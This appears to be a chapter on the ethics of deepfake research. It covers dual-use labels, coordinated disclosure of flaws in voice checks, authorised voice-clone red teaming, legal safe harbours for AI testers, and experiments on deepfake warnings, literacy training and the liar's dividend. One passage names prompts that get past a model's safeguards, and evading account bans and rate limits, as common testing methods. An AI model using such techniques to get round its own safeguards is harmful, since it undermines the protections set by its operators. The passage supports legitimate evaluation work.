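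### A biosecurity label on a deepfake survey

Biosecurity officials call the most worrying dual-use work "dual-use research of concern", or DURC. The advisory board's definition, quoted in *Prevention of the Development or Use of Biological Weapons*, covers only life-science research that people could directly misapply to threaten, for example, public health, agriculture or national security. The broader idea of dual-use research has never been limited to biology. *One Study, Two Paths* traces it to nuclear physicists who debated keeping their results secret, and also mentions cryptography and research on weaknesses in the power grid.

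Gazis and colleagues end their 2026 survey of deepfakes with a "DURC Statement". They say that the survey contains no code, datasets or operational instructions, and conclude that it poses no threat to public health or national security. They also acknowledge that deepfake research could aid misinformation, impersonation and the fabrication of evidence. They say they have taken "all necessary precautions" but do not list them.

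The conclusion is reasonable, because the survey reviews published methods and describes how deepfakes are made only in general terms, so it would save an abuser very little work. But the biosecurity label adds almost nothing to that judgement. A fake nude of a schoolteacher threatens neither public health nor national security, so research that made such images easier to produce could pass the same test. The statement doesn't mention sexual deepfakes, although the survey does.

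The label fits some parts of the survey better than others. Gazis and colleagues discuss forged military orders and invented battlefield events, which could threaten national security. The publisher MDPI lists research with military applications as an area of concern in *Research and Publication Ethics*. MDPI asks authors to flag such work and will consider a paper for peer review only if the public benefits outweigh the risks.

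A label is more useful when someone outside the team can act on it. Springer's policy, *Dual Use Research of Concern*, lets editors require a separate peer review of a paper's potential for misuse and decline to publish it if the risk outweighs the benefit, but this happens after the experiment. The hypothetical team's statement would be more useful if it identified the script that turns a portrait into a finished video, explained why the team is withholding it, and named the outsiders who agreed, before the team made the clip, that using an actor would not be enough.

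## The comparison with disclosing software flaws

A cloned voice that gets past a bank's voice check exposes a weakness that somebody can repair. In that respect it is more like a software flaw than a pathogen. Security researchers have long experience of deciding whom to tell about such flaws, and when. Their rules suit some deepfake research well, but they are a poor guide to whether a team should release a deepfake generator.

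### Full, coordinated and withheld disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds a flaw in a web browser that lets criminals steal passwords. Under full disclosure, the researcher publishes the details at once. Users can protect themselves and the browser company comes under pressure to act, but criminals get the details at the same time. If the researcher keeps the flaw secret, criminals learn nothing from the research, but anyone else who finds it can exploit it, and the company may never fix it. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which the researcher tells the company privately, then publishes once the flaw is fixed or a deadline passes.

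The usual deadline is 90 days. In 2021, Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, adopted a "90+30" rule (Willis, 2025). A company had 90 days to fix a flaw, and if it did, the team waited another 30 days for users to install the fix before publishing the details. Companies usually fix flaws in time. Of the 2,131 flaws given a 90-day deadline up to July 2025, Project Zero had disclosed only 95 before users had a patch (Project Zero, 2019, since updated).

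This record depends on four conditions: the software has an owner whom the researcher can identify, a fix is possible, the owner can get the fix to users, and somebody can confirm that it works. If no fix is possible, a 90-day wait may only delay telling the public about the flaw.

### A bank, a generator and the human ear

A voice-login system meets all four conditions, though less neatly than a browser does. The bank or its supplier can make the system stricter, add a test for synthetic speech, or ask callers for a second proof of identity, such as a code from an app. A bank that runs the system itself can make the change for every customer at once, but one that bought the system may have to wait for the supplier's update and then install it. Willis calls this delay the "upstream patch gap". A researcher who tells only the supplier could leave dozens of banks exposed without knowing it.

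To shorten such gaps, Project Zero began a trial in July 2025. About a week after reporting a flaw, it announces which product is affected and when the deadline expires, but gives no technical details. Willis argued that the announcement contains nothing that would materially help attackers find the flaw. The argument is weaker for a voice check, because a fraudster who read that one had a serious flaw would guess that it accepted cloned voices. It would be safer to warn the other banks privately. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* takes this approach to weaknesses that affect many projects at once. The company aims to notify everyone affected, and give them the help they need, before it publishes.

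Confirming the repair is harder than with most software. A repaired voice check may reject every clone in the original test but still accept one from another generator, which is a common failure in detectors. The researcher should retest it with generators that the supplier didn't use when making the repair. The bank also needs to count the genuine customers it now turns away. If it receives a million genuine calls a month, raising the rate of wrongful rejections from 1% to 2% would reject 10,000 more of them.

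Much the same applies to identity checks that compare a video selfie with a passport, and to generators that companies run as online services. If the imaginary team found that a commercial voice cloner accepted a politician's voice despite the company's rules, the team could tell the company privately, and the company could change the service for all its users.

A downloadable generator usually has an identifiable maker too, who may be able to add a watermark or a consent check to the next version. But people install security patches because the flaws put them at risk. Someone who uses a voice cloner for fraud has no reason to install a more restrictive version, and the maker can't recall the old one, as Microsoft found with VibeVoice. Advance notice of a release could still help banks and platforms prepare, but it wouldn't get the generator itself fixed.

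If most of the imaginary team's 1,000 participants believe the clip, the team has no vendor to report the flaw to, and nobody can issue a patch for human perception. Even if training helps people spot fakes, nobody can train millions of voters overnight. An organisation can, however, change its procedures so that they don't depend on employees recognising a fake voice. A company that makes staff ring back on a known number before they transfer money has fixed its payment procedure, even if they still can't tell a cloned voice from a real one.

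Coordinated disclosure is therefore a good model when a deepfake defeats a particular system that somebody runs and can change. It doesn't settle whether to publish a generator, and it is little help with a study of what voters believe. It is less clear whether the model suits some other weaknesses, such as the one Kim and colleagues found in deepfake detectors. That weakness comes from combining features that AI services already permit, and the services could reduce it only by making their products less useful or relying on imperfect detectors.

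### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

AI researchers have borrowed the language of software disclosure for years. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and called its staged release "an experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI's critics borrowed from the same field, as Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*. Two master's students at Brown University reproduced the model to show that withholding it was futile, and one of them pointed out that security researchers often wait only about a month before publishing, whereas OpenAI had waited several. A month is useful in computer security because a company can write a patch in that time, but no patch would stop readers from believing fake news.

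Shevlane and Dafoe propose working through a list of factors instead of borrowing another field's conclusions. The first factor is whether attackers would get the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or learning it from one another. Fraudsters can already download voice cloners, so they would learn little from an experiment showing that cloned voices fool people. A method that cloned voices far better than existing tools would give them a new capability. A few governments might be able to develop such a method themselves, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers, because many others have less talent and computing power.

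They reject the common excuse that another laboratory will soon publish the same thing. Researchers should instead ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" This is a good answer to the three imaginary laboratories that each released a voice cloner because they expected another to do so.

Attackers also have to be able to use what researchers publish, much the same point as Ovadya and Whittlestone's access ratchet. Sometimes they can turn defensive knowledge into an attack, as a forger does by testing fakes against a detector. The people who benefit most are in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", with enough skill to apply the research but not enough to have done it themselves. Who falls in this zone depends on what researchers release. Code mainly helps weaker programmers, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. A trained model helps people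 who couldn't afford to train their own.

Defenders may not need the publication either. Large technology companies employ many AI researchers, who may already have had the same idea. A public warning is also redundant when a technology has one obvious misuse, and most banks already know that criminals clone voices. A bank would learn much more from a report that its own voice check fails. Publication helps defenders only if they can apply what they learn, and it does more good if it prompts more people to work on a solution.

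The case against releasing generators depends mainly on whether an effective defence exists and how easily it can be distributed. For software flaws, companies can often write a patch within weeks and send it to users automatically. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a flaw in physical locks. In 2003 a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible. The only complete remedy was to replace each building's locks with a system that had no master key.

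Shevlane and Dafoe describe a fraud in which criminals telephoned a company using an imitation of a chief executive's voice. The fraud exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice. This weakness is harder to fix than a faulty lock because the habit is too useful to give up.

Detection, the most common reply to this argument, has limits. The makers of Grover, a model that writes fake news articles, used their detector to filter out the articles it could catch. The remaining articles were harder to detect unless the detector could train on many of them. Even an accurate detector of cloned voices might be impractical on the telephone, because somebody would have to monitor private calls, pay for the computing and deal with false alarms about genuine callers.

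Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They reason from the features of each field and do not measure how many attacks publication caused or prevented. They deliberately leave out the other benefits of open science, so a release that makes misuse worse might still be worthwhile.

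Their analysis gives less reason to worry about releasing an ordinary voice cloner now than it did in 2020, because so many are available. It still counts heavily against releasing a much better one, which would give attackers a new ability without making people any easier to protect.

### Testing a company with its own executive's voice

Some security firms stage controlled versions of the chief-executive fraud for their clients. This is red teaming in the traditional sense, in which the testers have authorisation, as Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues explain in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024). Authorisation separates the test from the crime, so a firm should have it in writing, from someone entitled to give it, before anyone makes a call. A client can authorise tests of its own staff and systems, but not of its bank or telephone provider.

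The contract also has to set the scope, including the dates, the departments the testers may call and what they may ask for. If a caller asks a finance clerk to start a payment, for example, the testers should make sure that no money can move. The contract should rule out cruel pretexts, such as a kidnapped relative. At least one person at the client needs to know about the test and be reachable throughout, so that a clerk who reports the call doesn't set off a police investigation.

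The firm needs the executive's consent as well as the company's. A company doesn't own its finance director's voice, even though it may own the telephone system, and an employment contract that mentions "security testing" is too vague to cover a clone. The executive should see the script and know who will hear the voice, whether the firm will record the calls and when it will delete the clone. Executives should also be free to refuse without giving a reason. If one refuses, the firm can ask another or test the same payment procedure with an impostor who doesn't use a voice clone.

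The employees who answer the calls can't consent in advance without spoiling the test. They deserve much the same care as participants in a deception experiment, including a prompt explanation afterwards. The firm should report results by department, and the client should promise not to discipline anyone who fails.

The most useful result is whether staff followed the procedure. A clerk who believed the voice but still rang back on a known number has passed. If many clerks skip that step because the procedure is slow or they are afraid to question a senior manager, the company has found a problem it can fix.

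### Testing without an invitation

Academics and journalists often want to test systems without an invitation from the owners. Someone who asks a commercial image generator for a fake nude, to see whether it refuses, may be breaking the company's terms of service. Longpre and colleagues reported in March 2024 that companies had suspended researchers' accounts without warning, explanation or any chance to appeal. Fear of suspension can also distort research, for example if researchers study text instead of images because offensive pictures seem more likely to get them into trouble. These observations come from informal discussions among the researchers and their colleagues, so they show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

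The group asked AI companies to make two promises. A legal safe harbour would protect good-faith testers from legal action by the company if they followed its rules for disclosing flaws. A technical safe harbour would protect their accounts from suspension. Abusers could pretend to be researchers, so companies might let trusted universities or non-profits decide who qualifies, or keep their normal enforcement and give suspended researchers a transparent way to appeal. The first option is better for deepfake tests because the university or non-profit could check a plan before anyone generates a picture of a real person.

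A company can promise not to take action against a tester, but it can't excuse the tester from laws against making certain images, or consent on behalf of the person shown in a fake nude.

Researchers also sought protection under US copyright law. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids bypassing technical locks on copyrighted works, including software, but officials consider exemptions every three years. In October 2024 they refused one for research on the "trustworthiness" of AI systems, according to IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024).

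The refusal partly helped testers. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Copyright Office saw no need to exempt several common methods because they don't violate Section 1201. These include using prompts that get past a model's safeguards, opening a new account after a ban and evading limits on the number of requests. But testers who break encryption for purposes other than security may still violate the section, and other anti-hacking laws still apply. Existing protections for security research may not cover tests for synthetic intimate images, because producing such an image is not necessarily a security failure.

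The law has changed little since. The U.S. Copyright Office accepted petitions until 24 August 2026 for the next round, in which renewed exemptions would run from October 2027 to October 2030. Four petitioners asked it to renew the exemption for good-faith security research, according to a September issue of *Policy Pulse* (2026), a weekly bulletin on security policy. The Office announced its proposed rule on 28 October. Simply renewing the security exemption would probably not help someone who tests whether a generator makes fake nudes.

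Official advice has become more favourable to outside testers. In July 2026, US, British, Dutch and Japanese agencies jointly published guidance on running disclosure programmes, including safe-harbour wording (another issue of *Policy Pulse*, 2026). But OpenAI and Google have begun offering their strongest hacking tools only to users they vet privately. *Policy Pulse* reported in September that neither company had published its criteria, and argued that this shuts out independent researchers. Longpre and colleagues had warned of similar favouritism in companies' research programmes.

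### Software disclosure under strain

AI is now straining software disclosure because it finds flaws faster than people can fix them. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports on Project Glasswing, through which Anthropic gives security researchers its AI models to find flaws. By 2 November, Anthropic's public ledger listed 5,276 confirmed, distinct flaws. Only 217 were marked as fixed, while another 4,866 were with the volunteers and companies who maintain the software.

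Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that that count leaves out flaws that Glasswing partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix quietly in their own products. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reported a later, higher count of 629 confirmed patches for 5,087 flaws at the end of November, but that is still only about one in eight.

Checking reports also takes time. The maintainer of cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, received 45 reports through Glasswing. He examined 34 and found that 19 did not describe vulnerabilities.

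Maintainers will soon have less time to fix flaws, even though they are falling behind. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, announced that Project Zero had dropped its extra 30 days because attackers with AI can work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. The 90-day deadline will fall to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028. The team is shortening it gradually because software companies warned that a sudden change could expose users to unfixed flaws.

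Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) sets a deadline of 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for others, for reports made from January 2027. The company says different people are increasingly finding the same flaws, so it no longer expects a flaw to stay secret for 90 days. It has also left some serious flaws unpublished past its existing deadline and is giving the software's maintainers another 30 days.

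Deepfake researchers should therefore be careful about copying the 90-day rule. A bank may be able to tighten its voice check in a week, but replacing voice login could take many months. Software researchers already allow more time for slow repairs. Project Zero made exceptions for Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws in computer processors, and Anthropic agrees on longer timetables for critical infrastructure.

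A team that defeats a bank's voice check should send the bank a report that a person has verified, with enough evidence to reproduce the failure. The team and the bank should agree on a deadline based on the repair needed. If the team used a free voice cloner, a fraudster could find the same weakness with the same tool, so the team should also urge the bank to add a temporary safeguard immediately, such as a code from an app.

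## Whether public demonstrations make people harder to fool

Some researchers, journalists and artists try to warn the public about deepfakes by showing people a convincing one and then explaining how they made it. These demonstrations attract a lot of attention, but it is much less clear that they help people tell real recordings from fake ones. A careless warning may mainly teach people to distrust everything they see.

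### From the Obama video to the Biden robocall

In April 2018 BuzzFeed published a video in which Barack Obama appears to insult Donald Trump from the Oval Office. After about 35 seconds the screen splits to show the comedian Jordan Peele, who has been supplying the voice and mouth movements. The video had more than 8.4 million views on YouTube alone, according to *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022).

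*In Event of Moon Disaster* (2019), a film from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, shows a deepfake of Richard Nixon delivering the address his speechwriter had prepared in case the Apollo 11 astronauts died on the Moon. An actor recorded the speech, one company converted the recording into Nixon's voice, and another redrew the mouth in genuine footage of Nixon. The directors, Francesca Panetta and Halsey Burgund, later put the film on a website that explains how they made it. Almost everyone knows that the astronauts came home, so the film is unlikely to mislead many viewers about what happened.

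The British artist Bill Posters has made deepfakes of living people. In 2019 Posters and Daniel Howe posted a video on Instagram in which Mark Zuckerberg seems to boast of controlling billions of people's stolen data. That November, during a British election campaign, Posters and the think tank Future Advocacy released clips in which Boris Johnson and Jeremy Corbyn appear to endorse each other for prime minister. The Zuckerberg video is mainly satire about a powerful man, and it is easier to defend on that ground than as a way of teaching viewers to spot deepfakes.

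Steve Kramer, an American political consultant, also said that his deepfake was meant to warn the country about the dangers of AI. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of Democrats received a call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their votes for November. Kramer had paid a magician $150 to make the recording. The call didn't reveal that the voice was fake, and it displayed the phone number of a former state party chair. Kramer admitted responsibility and gave his explanation about a month later, after the magician had spoken to NBC News.

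The US Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million for displaying a false phone number. The company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on every count in June 2025. His lawyers had argued that the national party did not recognise the primary, so there was no real election to suppress, and that Biden was not a declared candidate in it.

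Kramer's acquittal doesn't make the call a good demonstration. People who hung up and never saw the news learned nothing about AI, and some may have stayed at home on polling day. The regulator ruled within weeks that existing limits on robocalls cover cloned voices, so he could claim to have influenced policy. But playing officials a recording and fully explaining it could have made the same point without misleading any voters.

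### When a clip loses its explanation

If a demonstration deepfake saves its explanation for the end, anyone can cut the explanation off. This happened to a staged film that involved no AI. In 2018 a clip of two men on a motorbike snatching a child spread on WhatsApp in India. It came from a Pakistani child-safety campaign, but somebody had removed the ending, in which one of the men returns with a sign telling viewers to look after their children. The panic led to weeks of mob violence in which at least nine innocent people died.

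Two communication researchers at a British university tested the effect of a similar cut to the Obama video. They divided 2,005 people, chosen to resemble the UK population, into three groups. One saw only the four seconds containing the insult, another saw the first 26 seconds, and the third saw the whole video, including Peele. The researchers then asked participants whether Obama had ever called Trump the name used in the clip.

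The shortened versions deceived no more people than the full video (15% to 17% of each group answered yes), but they left more people unsure. About 35% of those who saw the four-second clip and 37% of those who saw the 26-second clip said they didn't know, compared with 27.5% of those who saw the full video. People who were unsure also trusted news on social media less, but the effect of the cut on trust was only about 0.015 points on a four-point scale.

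This is only weak support for demonstrations. The explanation reduced confusion about the clip it was attached to, but every participant saw some version of the video, so the experiment can't show whether watching a demonstration is better than watching nothing. It also didn't test whether the explanation made viewers harder to fool with another fake. About one in six people who saw the full explanation still said that Obama had used the insult, though some may have been guessing at what he says in private.

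Press coverage creates a different problem, called an attention hazard, by alerting potential abusers that a method exists. News reports about the Obama video named the free face-swapping program its makers used. In June 2019 the website Motherboard exposed DeepNude, a program for faking nudes of women, and the rush of visitors crashed the developer's server. The developer withdrew the program the next day, but people already had copies. Journalists had good reason to report on DeepNude, but they can usually explain what such a program does to its victims without naming it. A research team can also ask them not to name the tools behind a demonstration.

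News coverage also tends to alarm people without telling them what to do. In March 2021 Ternovski and colleagues searched five popular American news sites and found about 11,700 articles on deepfakes, 62.5% of which contained words such as "threat", "danger" or "worried". The search was rough and also picked up irrelevant articles, but it gives some idea of the warnings most people receive.

### Discernment and suspicion

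Suppose a charity shows people a demonstration deepfake. Before watching it, they label 60% of fakes and 20% of real clips as fake. Afterwards, they label 75% of fakes and 35% of real clips as fake. Both rates rose by 15 percentage points, so the viewers are no better at telling fakes from real clips, even though the charity could truthfully announce that its video helped people catch more fakes.

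One way to see this is to calculate balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to real and fake clips:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{share of fakes flagged} + \text{share of real clips accepted}}{2}$$

Before the video it is (60 + 80) / 2, or 70%. Afterwards it is (75 + 65) / 2, which is also 70%.

Psychologists often use another measure, sensitivity or $d'$, which separates people's ability to tell two things apart from their readiness to answer "fake":

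$$d' = z(\text{share of fakes flagged}) - z(\text{share of real clips flagged})$$

The function $z$ converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A person who is guessing scores 0, however often they say "fake". The charity's viewers go from

$$0.253 - (-0.842) = 1.10$$

to

$$0.674 - (-0.385) = 1.06$$

Their discernment has barely changed, and if anything has fallen slightly. They are simply readier to call things fake.

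That would be a bad tradeoff in ordinary life, where most clips are real. If someone watches 1,000 clips in a month and 20 are fake, the warning helps them catch three more fakes (15 instead of 12) but also makes them reject 147 more real clips (343 instead of 196).

The charity's starting figures are invented but realistic. In *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?* (2026), 20 reviewers judged real and AI-generated videos of crises. They correctly identified the generated videos 60.3% of the time and mislabelled real ones as generated 22.8% of the time.

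Other viewers start out even more suspicious. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 87 people 18 real clips and 18 generated ones, all without sound. Participants labelled 43% of the text-to-video clips from Google's Veo 3 as AI-generated, but also 36% of the real clips. They recognised real footage of natural scenery as real only about 48% of the time. A demonstration that makes people like these more suspicious could easily do more harm than good.

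### What a bare warning does

Ternovski and colleagues tested a short warning that computer scientists are increasingly concerned about deepfakes, which can make people appear to say things they never said. The warning gave no advice on spotting them. In the first of two online experiments, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. Half saw the actor's real performance and half saw a deepfake version. Some people in each half also saw the warning above the video.

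Everyone then rated how far they agreed that the video was a deepfake, on a scale from −3 to +3. The warning raised the average rating by 0.5 points for the fake and 0.73 points for the real video, so it didn't help people tell them apart. The difference between the two increases could be due to chance, so the results don't show that the warning raised suspicion of the real video more.

The second experiment used only a real clip, from 2002, in which the Republican Mitt Romney promises to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. This was an unusual position for a Republican, and all 1,925 participants in the analysis knew Romney's party. The warning raised the average deepfake rating by 0.26 points, and the share of people who thought the clip was fake rose from 24.2% to 34.6%. The warning also reduced the share who agreed that Romney had ever supported women's access to abortion, by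 14.1 percentage points.

The warning probably had more effect because of where it was placed. Someone who sees "WARNING" directly above a video may reasonably take it as a hint about that video, while a television report watched a week earlier might have much less effect. Ternovski and colleagues acknowledge this difference in timing, and caution that other ways of informing people may not have the same result. Their experiments are still a strong argument against issuing warnings on their own, particularly as the general warning in Clark and Lewandowsky's bribery experiment also failed to help people recognise the fake.

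### When viewers learn that a video was fake

Many demonstrations deceive viewers first and tell them the truth afterwards, on the theory that people remember being fooled. Weikmann, Greber and Nikolaou (2024) tested the effect of such a reveal on 951 people in Germany in *After Deception*. Participants received either a real or a fake news item, as audio, ordinary video or 360-degree video. They rated the credibility of media and their own ability to tell real from fake, then did so again after learning whether the item was real.

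People who learned that they had seen or heard a fake thought media less credible afterwards, whatever the fake's format, while people who had received the real item did not. Confidence in their own ability to spot fakes changed in both groups. A little less confidence might be healthy, since many people overestimate this ability. A fall in the credibility of media generally is harder to welcome, because the experiment gave people no better way to decide which items to trust.

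Labelling fakes from the start may not prevent them from making people doubt real videos. In *Seeing Is Not Believing*, Wolf, Samaradivakara and colleagues (2026) divided 100 people into two groups. One watched AI-generated videos clearly labelled as such, and the other watched videos made by people. Both then watched videos made by people. The first group reported more doubt about whether the later videos were authentic, less confidence in their own judgements and less social connection.

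This was a small study that relied largely on what people said about their own experience. It doesn't show how long the doubt lasted or how many real videos a viewer would go on to reject. Still, it suggests that even a clearly labelled demonstration can do harm, because the label can prevent a false belief about one clip but leave people less sure about the next.

### What lessons and practice can do

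Teaching people what to look for works better than just alarming them. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons on 1,200 Americans, keeping 1,112 after removing careless and otherwise unreliable responses. One group read a list of common flaws, such as merged fingers and impossible shadows. A second read the same list with an example picture for each flaw. A third looked for the flaws in a timed game. A fourth judged ten pictures and learned after each one whether they were right, but not why. The fifth read a paragraph on how AI generates images. A control group had no lesson.

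Everyone then judged ten fake pictures and five real ones. The last column below averages the first two, which gives the balanced accuracy:

| Lesson | Fakes recognised | Real pictures recognised | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.3% | 84.0% | 72.7% |
| List of flaws | 68.8% | 83.0% | 75.9% |
| List with example pictures | 74.3% | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| Game | 65.7% | 81.4% | 73.5% |
| Practice with right-or-wrong feedback | 60.0% | 84.3% | 72.1% |
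| How AI makes images | 64.5% | 84.0% | 74.2% |

Only the two lists clearly helped people recognise more fakes. The list with pictures helped most, with a gain of 13 percentage points, but recognition of real pictures was four points lower than in the control group. People therefore got better at telling real pictures from fakes, but by less than the 13-point gain implies.

The data from Geissler and colleagues don't fully support their conclusion that their lessons maintained trust in real images. The researchers treated a change of less than five points as too small to matter, and tested whether they could rule out anything larger. For the list with pictures, the results were compatible with anything from a gain of about one point to a loss of about nine, so they could not rule out a larger loss. Each person judged only five real pictures, which is too few to show whether trust was maintained.

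Two weeks later, the 764 people who returned judged new pictures. Those who had seen the list with examples recognised 68.4% of the fakes, compared with 63.5% in the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the benefit had apparently gone, although a gain of a few points might have remained, too small to detect in a group this size.

Guo and colleagues gave people longer training on a narrower task, recognising fake faces. One version combined a five-minute video on flaws found across five generators with ten practice questions. The other was shorter and covered only the generator the participant would be tested on. Both versions included an explanation with each practice answer.

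The general training sometimes made people less accurate. When they judged one picture at a time, it cut their accuracy with Stable Diffusion 3.5, a freely downloadable model, from 88.0% to 81.2%, while training on that model's own flaws raised accuracy from 89.4% to 97.4%. For pictures from OpenAI's GPT-5, general training made almost no difference, while specific training raised accuracy from 82.0% to 93.9%. General training also made people worse at recognising real photographs in the tests for three of the five generators, whereas specific training had no such clear effect. A long list of possible flaws gives people more reasons to reject a real picture.

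People scrolling through social media don't know which generator made a suspicious picture. Training on one generator's fakes might suit moderators dealing with many fakes from one app. General training is closer to what a public campaign could offer, but it is also the kind that made some people unfairly suspicious.

Guo and colleagues found no significant fall in accuracy five months later. This seems to contradict the two-week result, but the two teams measured different things. Geissler and colleagues compared people who had taken a lesson with people who hadn't, using pictures of many subjects. Guo and colleagues had no untrained group and compared people with their own earlier scores on the same kind of face. Their participants also had much more practice. About a third of them didn't return, and those who did may have been more interested. The effects of longer practice seem likely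 to last longer, but these two experiments don't prove it.

The results on feedback are easier to reconcile. Learning only that an answer was wrong didn't help Geissler and colleagues' participants, who still had to work out what they had missed. Guo and colleagues explained each answer but didn't test the explanations separately from the video. Still, a demonstration that invites people to guess should probably explain the answer as well as reveal it.

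Teaching people to spot fake videos may be harder than teaching them to spot fake photographs. A flaw in a video may last only a few frames, while a viewer can study the fingers in a photograph for as long as they like. Vogler, Rauchfleisch and de Seta (2025), in *The Short-Term Impact of an On-Site Literacy Intervention on Discerning Deepfake Videos*, tested 1,361 people in Switzerland on ten-second clips. A brief lesson had no direct effect, although its impact varied with people's media literacy and previous experience of deepfakes. *Deepfakes* (2024), a Swiss report on what appears to be the same experiment, adds that the advice didn't make people disproportionately likely to call real videos fake.

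Two results that are more optimistic also support practical advice. Huang and Hu (2025), in *A Warning is Not Enough. Teach Me How to Spot Deepfakes*, found that tips on recognising deepfakes improved detection among Americans. Accuracy was still high a week later in every group, so the tips may not be the reason. A researcher reported in The Conway Daily Sun that written information and interactive games both helped people recognise political deepfakes. The game in Geissler and colleagues' experiment had no clear effect, so a game's design probably matters more than the format itself.

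### Whether visible flaws are worth teaching

Teaching people to look for merged fingers becomes useless once generators can draw hands properly. Guo and colleagues looked for 18 kinds of flaw in 100 pictures from each generator. They found 13 kinds in the pictures from StyleGAN3, a 2021 model, but only five in those from GPT-5, and none of the GPT-5 pictures had malformed teeth or mismatched earrings.

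The most common remaining sign in GPT-5's faces was an overly perfect, idealised look. Teaching people to rely on this sign is risky because professional portraits of real people often look idealised too, and someone making a fake can try asking for an ordinary snapshot. Geissler and colleagues' list included a similar tip, and many of Guo and colleagues' participants said they were still relying on this sign five months later.

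Newer fakes are not always harder to spot. Before any training, Guo and colleagues' participants spotted faces from GPT-5 more easily than those from StyleGAN2, which dates from 2020. But people can quickly lose their ability to spot fakes as video generators improve. In the 2026 study of crisis videos, reviewers spotted 68.6% of the clips from openly available generators but only 40.7% of those from the commercial generator Seedance 2.0. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May* (2026) likewise reports that people's accuracy often approaches chance as generators improve.

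The five-month result can't settle this question either, because the follow-up used the same five generators. It suggests that people can remember a lesson, but the follow-up didn't test whether the lesson works on newer models. Anyone who teaches people to spot visible flaws should expect to rewrite the material often and to tell people when old advice no longer works, because someone who still counts fingers may feel sure that a fake with perfect hands is real.

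Habits that don't depend on how a clip looks should last longer. Viewers can ask who first posted the clip, whether a reliable outlet has confirmed it and what was cut from either end. Geissler and colleagues point out that checks such as searching for a picture's source take time and effort, and that people have to repeat them for every suspicious picture. People therefore have good reason to save these checks for decisions that matter, such as whether to share an accusation or send money.

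### The liar's dividend

Suspicion can also help people who have something to hide, because they can dismiss a genuine recording as fake. According to Brookings' *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes and actual deepfakes*, the legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for this benefit. They argue that realistic deepfakes make such denials more believable.

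False accusations of fakery can also hurt innocent people. Ternovski and colleagues describe a Pennsylvania woman whom police accused of making a deepfake of teenage cheerleaders vaping. Forensic experts found no evidence that anyone had manipulated the video, and the arresting officer admitted relying on his "naked eye".

Grohmann, Halle and Appel, in *Deepfake! A Liar’s Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, tested whether politicians benefit from falsely calling a real video a deepfake. They showed 182 people in Germany, most of them students, a genuine video of one of two American state politicians slurring their words during a speech. Participants read a claim that the politician had been drunk, then an invented statement in which the politician either apologised or said that the video was a deepfake.

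The politicians were rated much higher as leaders when they falsely blamed a deepfake than when they apologised, scoring 4.39 and 4.07 compared with 2.97 and 3.01 on a seven-point scale of leadership ability. Participants who read the denial were also more inclined to think that the video was manipulated, with averages of 5.21 and 4.12 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.09 and 3.32 after an apology. The denial made no difference to people's general trust in the media.

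Denying the video instead of apologizing raised the politicians' perceived leadership by about 1.22 points, but only 0.20 of that came through the belief that the video was fake. Much of the rest may reflect the damage done by an apology, which admits to being drunk at work. The experiment shows that lying can be better for a politician than confessing, but it had no group in which the politician stayed silent. The participants also couldn't vote for either politician and probably knew nothing about them.

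Earlier experiments by Schiff and colleagues included a condition in which the politician said nothing. According to Grohmann and colleagues' summary, politicians gained support by calling a written report of a scandal misinformation. When there was a video, casting general doubt on the evidence worked no better than saying nothing, though some signs suggested that blaming political opponents could help. Participants were somewhat familiar with about half of those videos, which may have made them harder to deny. So a liar probably does best when the recording is new and the public hasn't seen independent confirmation.

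None of these experiments showed people a demonstration fake and then gave them a false denial, so it is unknown how much a demonstration adds to the liar's dividend. The closest evidence is the Romney result, in which a general, true warning about deepfakes made people less likely to accept a politician's real words. A politician caught on tape could try the same thing by mentioning that deepfakes exist, without claiming that the recording is one.

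### A demonstration worth making

A good demonstration should mix real and fake clips, and teach people to accept the real ones as well as reject the fakes. It should explain each answer and show how to check a source. It should not tell people that they can no longer believe anything they see, because that is false and helps liars.

The makers of a demonstration deepfake should assume that somebody will cut their video into pieces. A label across the face throughout is safer than an explanation at the end, because even a four-second excerpt will include it. Someone determined can still crop or blur the label, and without it, a fake in which the speaker says something absurd or trivial will do less damage than one in which a candidate confesses to a crime.

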